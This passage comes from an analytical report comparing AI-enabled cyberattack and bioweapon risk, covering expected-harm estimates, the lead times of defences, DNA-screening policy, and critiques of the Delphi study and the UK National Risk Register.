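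They also estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have cost about $100 billion. If worms can't get much worse than that, they can't raise the mean cyber loss to anywhere near the $500 billion that would reverse the invented ranking. A trillion-dollar loss would then have to come from another kind of attack, such as one that disables the power grid or the payments system for a long time.

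*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers more types of attack. For each of nine scenarios, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one kind of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, the expected damage without AI is $102 million a year, based on 10 groups making 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success.

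With the AI models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for espionage by top state teams and ransomware against large companies, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how they produced the estimates. For eight of the nine scenarios, they used language models to simulate cybersecurity experts. In the scenario that human experts also estimated, the humans expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models also don't treat extreme losses separately, so they don't help much in comparing cyber risk with the risk of a pandemic.

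### How much harm AI adds

AI-attributable harm is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. It is more relevant than total expected harm to someone deciding what to do about AI models, while a hospital or civil-defence agency has to prepare for the total.

Total harm and AI-attributable harm can rank risks differently. Suppose AI has doubled the invented cyber rate, from 0.10 to 0.20 events a year, but has raised the biological rate only from 0.98% to 1% a year. Biology still leads in total harm, with $100 billion a year to cyber's $6 billion. But AI adds $3 billion a year to cyber harm and $2 billion to biological harm, so cyber leads in AI-attributable harm. An attack that involved AI isn't automatically AI-attributable, because the attacker might have managed it without AI.

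The published studies give estimates with and without an AI capability, and the difference is a rough measure of what the capability adds. In the table, each death counts as $10 million.

| Source | Harm that AI adds in a year |
|---|---|
| Righetti, lone attackers causing an epidemic | 12,000 deaths, or $120 billion |
| Reviewers of Righetti, same event | 6,000 deaths, or $60 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, human-caused epidemic | $12 billion at 100,000 deaths per epidemic, $300 billion at 2.5 million |
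| Halstead and Righetti, first major worm attack, from their risk model | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Halstead and Righetti, all data-damaging worms, from their survey | Half to four-fifths of a total in the tens of billions |

Biology leads in most of these comparisons, but the worm survey's estimates overlap with the low end of the epidemic survey's. Neither GovAI study covers a whole channel. Righetti leaves out states and biological agents such as anthrax, and the worm study leaves out ordinary ransomware, espionage and attacks on power grids.

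Ordinary cybercrime may well add more than worms do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if rapidly. The $24 billion difference is the effect of faster progress, not of AI as a whole, and much of it would come from fraud that uses deepfakes and personalised messages. If such fraud counts as a cyberattack, which depends on the definition, cyber has a large and fairly predictable annual cost that a tally of catastrophes would miss.

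Safeguards reduce AI-attributable harm by a much larger proportion than total harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Total risk falls by about two-thirds, while the part above the 0.3% baseline falls by almost nine-tenths, from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. With an average of 1 million deaths per epidemic, the harm added by AI would fall from $95 billion a year to $10 billion, which is well within the range of the cyber estimates.

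All of these differences also assume a capability that may not exist yet, so the ranking has to account for timing. Suppose the cyber capability would add $20 billion a year and the biological one $120 billion. If someone gives the cyber capability a 70% chance of being available to attackers next year and the biological one a 10% chance, the expected additions for that year are $14 billion and $12 billion, and cyber ranks slightly higher. Biology ranks higher if its capability is more than a sixth as likely as the cyber one.

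Those probabilities are invented, but some evidence supports the difference between them. Halstead and Righetti think their bar has not been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. For biology, forecasters in the later survey expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI in biology before, so these figures may be too low.

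### When ranges overlap

Righetti estimates 14,000 deaths a year for his AI scenario, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. At $10 million per death, that is $140 billion a year, with a range from $12 billion to about $3 trillion. Suppose a forecaster puts the harm from AI-enabled worms at $30 billion a year, with a 90% range from $5 billion to $180 billion. The median is in line with the worm survey, but the range is invented for this example.

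The biological range overlaps most of the cyber range, but if both uncertainties are roughly log-normal and independent, there is about a 78% chance that the biological figure is larger. That chance drops to about 35% at $1 million per death, and is 50% at about $2.1 million. A forecaster can report this probability alongside the ranking, and can decide in advance how high it must be before calling one risk worse. Someone who requires 80% could not rank these two risks from these estimates, even at the higher value per death.

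For more complicated models, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends fitting a distribution to each expert's estimates, drawing many random samples, and calculating the total risk from each. Comparing the cyber and biological totals across thousands of samples gives the same kind of probability without assuming that the result follows a particular distribution.

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths is a median. If the uncertainty is log-normal, a long tail of very bad outcomes raises the mean to nearly 60,000. The worm estimate has a median of $30 billion and a mean of about $54 billion, a smaller gap because its range is narrower. Biology's lead therefore grows from about 5 to 1 on medians to about 11 to 1 on means. A ranking by expected harm should use means, but this favors the more uncertain estimate, and the mean depends heavily on the part of the range that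 nobody can check.

More years of data won't narrow the biological range quickly. Fifty years without a deliberately caused epidemic of this size would rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about 6% a year. That record couldn't distinguish 1% a year from 0.06%, and the invented ranking reverses between those two rates.

The order of arrival is more certain, at least for events above $10 billion. With a cyber rate of 0.11 a year, a cyber event has an 88% chance of coming first even if the biological rate is 1.5%. The biological rate would have to be near the top of Righetti's range, 13%, for the two to be about equally likely to come first. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 respondents also most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as the likely source of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They named deliberate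 weaponization of AI less often.

### Testing the assumptions

Rates are probably not constant. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* reports that insured cyber losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025, and suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions after Mythos. Part of the rise in losses presumably comes from more companies buying insurance. CyberCube, a risk-modelling company, already has a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* says Mythos may have started such a period, but adds that AI can also strengthen defences.

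If both rates rise by the same proportion, each risk's chance of coming first and the ratio of expected harms stay the same. The ranking changes only when one rate grows faster. Suppose the biological rate starts at 0.03% a year, half the level at which the invented ranking reverses, and doubles every year while the cyber rate stays the same. The expected annual harm from biological events passes that from cyber events after one year, and the expected cumulative harm does so after about 1.8 years. The formula for the chance of at least one event still works with rising rates if the forecaster replaces H × r with the sum of the rates for each year.

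The two channels are probably not independent. For example, someone could publish a powerful model without safeguards and make both kinds of attack easier at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that such dependence can change the chance of severe losses happening together, but the expected total loss is still the sum of the expected losses from each channel.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that safeguards fail everywhere, and that both invented rates are ten times higher if they fail and zero otherwise. Expected annual harm stays at $6 billion and $100 billion. But the chance of suffering both a trillion-dollar cyberattack and a trillion-dollar biological attack within ten years rises from about 0.03% to about 0.25%. The ranking stays the same, but the case for preparing for both at once is stronger.

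One attack can also make the other worse. A cyberattack that shuts hospitals during an epidemic would cause deaths that belong to both channels. An analyst has to assign these deaths to one channel or list them separately, because counting them in both would inflate the total.

Events within a channel can also cluster. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits from the US National Security Agency that a group known as the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017, and both attacks came within three months of the leak. Under a model that assumes independent events, two such attacks so close together would be very unlikely. Clustering makes both a quiet decade and a very bad year more likely than the formula implies.

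Defenders may respond to the first attack. Suppose that after the first cyber event above $10 billion, companies improve their security enough to halve the rate of later ones. The chance of at least one in ten years is still 86%, because the improvement comes after the first event. The expected number falls from 2 to about 1.4, and the expected harm over the decade falls from $60 billion to about $43 billion. Biology's lead grows, since defences against pathogens have not improved in this example.

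If governments responded to the same cyberattack by restricting dangerous AI models of every kind, and the biological rate also halved, expected harm would fall by about 28% in both channels and the ranking would not change. Some respondents to the 2026 survey expected warning events of this kind to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, an early cyberattack might reduce the danger from biology. But there would be no such warning if the first serious event were a pandemic, which has a probability of about 5% in the invented example.

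## Deciding what to act on first

To decide where to spend its next dollar, a government needs to know which risk does more expected harm, how much harm each possible action would prevent for its cost, and whether the action would be ready in time. Suppose that biological attacks do $100 billion of expected harm a year and cyberattacks do $6 billion, as in the earlier invented example, and that the government can choose among three hypothetical programmes.

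| Programme | Cost a year | Harm it prevents in a year | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biological programme | $100 million | 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion | $10 |
| Cyber programme | $200 million | 10% of $6 billion, or $600 million | $3 |
| Large biological programme | $10 billion | 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion | $0.50 |

The government should fund the small biological programme first and the cyber programme second. The large biological programme prevents the most harm, but it costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. A government that funded work on the worse risk without comparing costs and benefits could easily have chosen the large programme.

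The benefit of extra money or staff also depends on how much work others are already doing. Joshua, Janika and Tessa of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. One person could make a large difference on this problem, unless people avoid it because it is too hard.

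### The start-by date

Lead time is how long a defence takes to put in place once work on it begins. Subtracting it from the expected date of the threat gives the start-by date, the latest time at which work can begin if the defence is to be ready. Here is an invented example:

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Threat expected | In 1 year | In 4 years |
| Lead time of the defence | 6 months | 5 years |
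| Start-by date | 6 months from now | 1 year ago |

The biological threat arrives three years later than the cyber threat, but work on a defence against it has to start 18 months earlier than work on the cyber defence to finish in time. A biological defence that starts late is still useful. If work starts today, people will be unprotected for one year, and each month of further delay adds another month.

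If separate teams can build the two defences, both should start now or soon. The order matters when one team has to build both, one after the other. Suppose each defence halves the harm from its threat, and each threat does its full annual harm from the day it arrives, again $6 billion for cyber and $100 billion for biology. Starting with cyber delays the biological defence by six months, which adds $25 billion of harm. Starting with biology leaves the cyber threat unopposed for four and a half years, which adds $13.5 billion, so the team should start with biology.

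But the start-by date alone doesn't justify that choice. If biology's annual harm were less than nine times cyber's, the team should do the cyber job first, because that would delay the longer biology job by only six months. The choice also depends on severity, lead time, and whether the two jobs need the same people.

Planning around the expected date of a threat is also risky. If that date is a median, a defence finished exactly on time has only a 50% chance of being ready before the threat arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives the biological threat a one in ten chance of arriving within two years, and the defence takes five years to build. Someone who wants a 90% chance of being ready should have started three years ago. For a hospital's network defences, the relevant date is the first-use date, which may be much later than the capability date.

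### How long real defences take

Installing a software fix can take minutes, but organisations often leave it for months. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited in May. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that every health service organisation the attack infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. In 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies only two weeks to fix any recent flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

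Replacing old systems takes years. The British government told hospitals in 2014 to plan to stop using Windows XP by April 2015, and some were still using it when WannaCry struck. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office listed the ten old federal systems most in need of modernization, which were about 8 to 51 years old. If a cyber threat is one year away, there is time to patch, but probably not enough time to replace old systems.

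In biology, the best-documented lead time is for DNA screening. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains that building a virus from scratch mainly requires its genome sequence, which is usually free online, and synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders check each one for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Scientists showed the danger in 2002 by synthesising poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US practice since then as a series of reactive steps by government and private organisations.

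The latest step, a new DNA screening policy, takes about two and a half years from order to full effect. President Trump ordered it in May 2025. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

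The rest of the world could take longer. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide do screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

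A defence that takes this long may be out of date by the time it is ready. Joshua and colleagues say that scientists can now assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They add that AI agents may get past many current screening methods unless suppliers update those methods. They are optimistic about the fixes but prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less reliable than they hoped. The new US policy addresses part of the problem by covering orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA.

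Other biological defences have very different lead times. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national wastewater testing system in September 2020 and had more than 400 sites by February 2022, but they were testing for a virus that scientists had already sequenced. A vaccine can take under a year, as it did for COVID-19, or more than a decade. One that protected monkeys from Ebola in 2005 did not receive US approval until December 2019.

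Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air of pathogens that nobody has identified, so building owners could install them years before an attack, while vaccine makers usually need to know the pathogen first. ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but installation is slow. If owners upgraded only when their ventilation equipment wore out, and that equipment lasted 20 years, half of buildings would still lack the protection after a decade.

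### The case for starting with the nearer risk

Defenders understand cyber risk better than biological risk, so they are less likely to waste money on it. SecureBio says cybersecurity experts had warned for years that models were passing milestones that would make them useful in real attacks, while people in biology don't agree on what should count as dangerous. If Amodei is right that proper investment would let cyber defence keep up, early spending could also prevent a large share of the harm.

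The harm from delaying cyber defence is also more certain. Criminals already use AI to break into networks, so a hospital that waits a year to improve its security is exposed to them for that year. Money spent on a biological defence might guard against an attack that would never have happened.

Defenders also learn from attacks what works, and a successful defense can leave behind institutions that help against later threats. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, which gave them time to find and fix weaknesses. SecureBio considers this a success but says it worked "only because a single company chose to act responsibly". When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public two months later, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew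 the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. Two months was little time to build an institution, but the experience with Mythos clearly hadn't produced a procedure for handling Fable.

Work on biology can also build institutions. Joshua and colleagues expect governments to learn from DNA screening how to check customers, set international standards and write rules for other biological technologies.

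None of these reasons to act early is evidence that cyber risk is more severe. The argument about learning may even suggest that it is less severe, because people can only learn from attacks that they survive and recover from. Always starting with the nearest risk also means that if a new threat appears every year, nobody ever starts the five-year project.

### The case for starting with the graver risk

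Acting first on the more severe risk makes sense if its harm would be permanent and could come without warning. Cyber damage is usually easier to repair than the harm from a contagious pathogen, so people can recover from more mistakes in cyber defence.

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to build a defence. Suppose a small biological attack occurs two years before a large one, and the defence takes five years to build. Even if the government starts work the day after the small attack, the defence will be three years late. The first unmistakable sign of biological danger could be an attack. SecureBio argues for setting up independent tests and access controls in advance because biological capabilities are harder to observe than cyber ones.

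*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes an exercise that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. The report calls misuse of AI in biology "a plausible near-term risk" and urges action now.

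The exercise's designers scripted the 60 million deaths, though, so the figure reflects what they considered worth preparing for and isn't an estimate of how likely it is. The exercise also can't show that anyone has both the intention and the skill to carry out such an attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, cites a study in which biological agents accounted for only 0.02% of historical terrorist attacks. AI from 2025 also gave novices no measurable help in Active Site's laboratory trial.

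Money seems to be less of an obstacle than skill. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes how two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, partly from DNA they received by mail. But those scientists were experts. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had millions of dollars and up to two dozen technical members.

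The estimates are speculative, but that is a much stronger objection to an expensive defence than to a cheap one. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and reduces the annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points. It prevents 100 expected deaths a year at $1 million each, far below the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death. If the estimated reduction is ten times too high, the cost rises to $10 million per death and the measure is still worth buying. If the estimate is 100 times too high, the cost is $100 million per death and the measure is no longer worth buying.

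### The letters of June and August 2026

Two letters in 2026 asked for action on these risks. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* came out in June from two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* followed in August.

| | June letter on DNA screening | August letter on cyber defence |
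|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | US legislators | All organisations, security companies, governments and AI companies |
| Main requests | A legal duty to screen orders and customers and to keep records | Urgent repairs, AI tools for defenders, and money for essential services |
| Timing | Congress should act "this session", but no date for an attack | Attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months |
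| Severity | A bad actor "could cause outsized harm", with no number of deaths | Hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure are at risk, with no number of deaths or dollars |

Neither group of signatories ranks the two risks. Altman and Amodei signed the June letter and their companies backed the August one, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the risks.

The June signatories are careful in their claims about AI. They call the evidence on present-day biological threats "genuinely mixed" and see only a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode. They also say that the case for screening is decades old and doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. One signatory is Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article in Fortune had a less careful headline, in which the chief executives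 warn that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons.

Press coverage also changed the August letter's message slightly. The signatories wrote that they had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and, separately, that attacks would grow in the coming months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) combined the two statements and reported that organisations "now only have months to prepare". The signatories never said how long the window would last, though Axios' reading is a natural one. CBS News kept the signatories' phrase in its headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

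If the window lasts only months, much of what the August signatories want will come too late. Organisations can patch software and tighten access in that time, but few can replace an old system. Where patching would interrupt essential services, the signatories recommend other protections, which could be ready sooner. The June signatories were in a hurry for a different reason. The law they wanted would take years to have its full effect, so they had to ask for it before they could prove it was needed.

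The two campaigns would draw on mostly different money. DNA suppliers and their customers would probably pay most of the cost of screening, while the August signatories want governments and AI companies to fund cyber defence at hospitals, water utilities and local governments. The campaigns would also rely mainly on different authorities. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Secretary of Commerce write the screening rules, whereas CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

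Work on the two risks could compete for the same experts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already writes cybersecurity standards, and the new White House policy also requires it to set standards for DNA screening and test the screening tools. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding. CSIS objected to cuts that the Trump administration had proposed at NIST and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. CISA may also get more biological work. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes bills from September that would have CISA protect genetic data and biotechnology infrastructure from malicious actors. More money for these agencies would do more to ease this competition than ranking the two risks would.

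### What became of the screening bill

Congress had not passed a screening requirement by 12 November 2026. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 January, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. House members introduced another screening bill on 31 August, almost three months after the letter. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as still in committee. In November, NTI was urging the sponsors to combine the two bills.

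A third bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has moved further, but it would not require anyone to screen. The House sent it to the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). According to the summary in the House Science Committee's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the bill authorises NIST to do research and bring government and industry together on technical standards, which would help people screen better.

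Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that both parties and the industry support screening, and names congressional gridlock among the obstacles delaying it.

The White House policy achieves part of what the June signatories wanted. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, who must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, and a future administration could revise it. Terrorists are unlikely to be federally funded, so much of the benefit depends on whether suppliers choose to screen everyone.

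NTI now wants Congress to pass a law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The current bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by then, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. NTI proposes giving the Commerce Department one year to write the rules. If Congress passed a law in March 2027 and the department met that deadline, the rules would be finished in March 2028, 21 months after the letter, and suppliers might then need more time to comply.

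## Checking published rankings of AI risks

Legislators seldom estimate these risks themselves. They are more likely to cite a ranking that someone else has published, and even a careful ranking may have nothing to say about cyber against biology. Eight questions help a reader find out:

1. Do cyberattacks and biological attacks have separate scores?
2. Is it clear which event each score is for, including its minimum size?
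3. Is the period clear?
4. Do probability and severity have separate figures?
5. Are both kinds of harm in comparable units?
6. Is there a baseline without AI?
7. Is the uncertainty visible, including disagreement among the people who gave the figures?
8. Is the order of harm separate from the order in which to act?

If the answer to the first question is no, readers can't fix the ranking, because no later calculation can separate two risks that share a score. They can sometimes fix the other faults, for instance by converting a two-year probability into a five-year one. A document that lists risks without ranking them doesn't have to pass most of these tests.

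### What the Delphi study measured

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

The survey covered 24 risks, and for severity the experts rated only those in their own fields. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Experts did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against AI risks. Two of the 24 categories include both cyber and biological harm:

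| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity from 1 to 5, business as usual | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | 12% (no interval in figures) | 12% (no interval in figures) |

The study can't rank cyber risk against biological risk because it puts both in one category. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a cyber catastrophe and a 1% chance of a biological one could enter 21%, and so could an expert who believed the reverse.

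Comparing the two categories doesn't help either, because "dangerous capabilities" also includes both weapons development and cyber-offence. The first category covers people using AI as a weapon, while the second also covers harm from misaligned or malfunctioning systems. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

Cyberattacks may dominate the category, but a reader can't cite the study for that. Saeri and colleagues published five expert comments on weapons and cyberattacks, chosen partly for being representative. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biological and chemical tools only in passing. The biosecurity experts in the earlier forecasting survey put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years. If the Delphi experts agreed, biology would account for less than a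 tenth of the 21%. But nobody asked them whether they did, and some of the remainder might come from drones or nuclear weapons.

### Where the Delphi study is weaker

Even with separate categories, experts could have read "catastrophic" in different ways. One argued that cyberattacks already cost more than "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". This expert had evidently divided the study's $100 billion threshold by five years and was adding up many attacks. Someone who counted only single events might use the estimate by Henderson and colleagues that a cyber event costing $100 billion to $250 billion happens about once in 206 years, which is about a 2.4% chance over five years. Two experts with the same beliefs about cyberattacks could therefore give answers near 100% and near 2%.

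The scale also lists ten ways an event can count as a catastrophe, including lost privacy and damaged democracy. Its example for infrastructure is "multiple countries without power". Read literally, that would include the 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal, which was far less harmful than a million deaths. Cyberattacks can meet this criterion much more easily than pathogens can, and it adds to the mismatch between the thresholds for deaths and money.

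The missing baseline also affects the cyber part of the score more than the biological part. An expert rating a different risk asked whether harm meant "some notion of absolute harm" or a contrast with a world without AI. The study's two scenarios don't answer this, since they differ in policy and both include AI. Cybercrime would cost a great deal even without AI, whereas biological attacks have been rare, so an expert who counted all harm instead of only the harm caused by AI would inflate the cyber part more. The Forecasting Research Institute partly avoided this problem in its 2026 survey by asking separate questions about defined events, some of them under different assumptions about AI progress.

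Dividing 100 points among levels of harm is a good way to ask about probability and severity together, but the published ranking loses much of that information because it uses the average level on the five-point scale. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm, which for deaths and injuries means 1 to 99 casualties, scores 3. A risk with a 60% chance of doing negligible harm and a 40% chance of killing more than a million people ranks lower, with a score of 2.6.

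The real results show this to a lesser degree. False information ranks fifth by average severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals, isn't in the top five, even though its chance of catastrophe is about 17%. Readers can correct for this with MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive version of the data that lets them switch from the average to any single level of harm.

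For a third ranking, all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity, so a ranking by concern is evidently a poor substitute for a ranking by severity.

The 95% intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts disagreed far more than the intervals suggest. If all 84 experts who claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks rated that category, an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Because the average was 21%, many must have answered well below that and some far above it.

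### What the Delphi study does well

Saeri and colleagues state the period, publish the thresholds and share their data with anyone who wants it. They acknowledge most of the weaknesses, including that one category can cover very different threats. They accepted this because splitting the categories would have lengthened an already long survey.

Saeri and colleagues also report that 163 of the 826 people they could track through direct invitations and referrals completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more willing to do so. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. The researchers report that the answers were within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. This is weak reassurance, because an order of magnitude below 21% is about 2%. The answers also date from late 2025, before anyone outside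 Anthropic knew about Mythos.

On the last question of the checklist, they separate how dangerous a risk is from what should be done about it. They didn't ask which measures would work or how much those measures would cost, and they say their priorities rest on perceived danger without a cost-benefit analysis. They also don't treat the fall from 21% to 12% as proof that weapons and cyberattacks are easy to control, because risks that start high have more room to fall and each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

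### How the results reached the public

MIT Sloan's press release of 3 June, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), kept the full definition of catastrophe, including the words "or comparable harms". It also repeated the warning against adding the probabilities together, because the categories overlap. For example, adding the two probabilities in the table above could count the same AI-designed pathogen twice.

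On 27 July, Axios reported the results in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. The article's first sentence gives one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do "mass harm that could kill millions". The experts gave no probability for that. Their 21% also covers a $100 billion loss with no deaths, according to the definition later in the article.

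Axios then writes that five risks "stood out with higher probabilities", but those five are the risks with the highest average severity. If the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe, misalignment would replace false information in the top five. Axios also reports that the chances remained above 10% with mitigations, which is true of only three of the five. Competitive dynamics, the race between AI developers, falls to 7%, and false information isn't among the risks that Saeri and colleagues put above 10%.

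The category's full name is the most misleading element for this comparison because it begins with "Cyberattacks". Someone who reads about millions of deaths and then finds "Cyberattacks" near the top of the list could easily conclude, wrongly, that the study found that experts expect cyberattacks to kill millions.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the government's National Security Risk Assessment. Officials score each risk's "reasonable worst-case scenario" from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. This scenario is the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood score for cyberattacks therefore reflects the chance of one serious scenario, not of the smaller attacks that happen all the time.

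The matrix in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has one general entry for cyberattacks and three for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons:

| Entry | Likelihood over two years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack (risk 11) | 5–25% | 3, moderate |
| CBRN attack (risk 8) | 5–25% | 2, limited |
| CBRN attack (risk 9) | 1–5% | 4, significant |
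| CBRN attack (risk 7) | Below 1% | 5, catastrophic |

The register doesn't fully pass the first test because it doesn't score biological attacks separately, and a nerve agent and a contagious virus differ greatly in how far their harm can spread. But its three CBRN entries improve on the Delphi study's single figure because they give a probability for each size of event, which is a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's list.

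The cyberattack is more harmful than the mildest CBRN attack and less harmful than the other two, so whether cyber ranks above CBRN depends on which CBRN attack is used for the comparison. In 2023 ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reported that the government considered cyberattacks more severe than small-scale CBRN attacks such as the Salisbury poisoning. The article states the scale correctly, but its headline omits "small-scale". Compared with the largest CBRN attack, the cyberattack would have ranked as less severe.

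Expected harm doesn't establish which risk should rank higher either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* explains that a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. At 200 deaths and a likelihood of 5–25%, a cyberattack would cause 10 to 50 expected deaths over two years. If the catastrophic CBRN attack had a 0.5% chance, it would have to kill between 2,000 and 10,000 people to match that range. Its impact score of 5 is too broad to show whether it would, since the same score covers a national power outage and a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill.

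The register gives the likelihood of malicious risks over two years, because threats from people can change quickly, and of all other risks over five. Both kinds appear in the same matrix. Cyberattacks and CBRN attacks are both malicious, so their likelihoods can be compared directly. A cyberattack and a natural pandemic are both rated 5–25% likely, but the cyberattack's rating covers two years and the pandemic's covers five. At a constant rate, 5–25% over two years is about 12–51% over five.

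Verbal labels for likelihood are even less reliable than the percentage bands. The government's guide describes a 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's account of new cyber risks calls the same band "highly unlikely".

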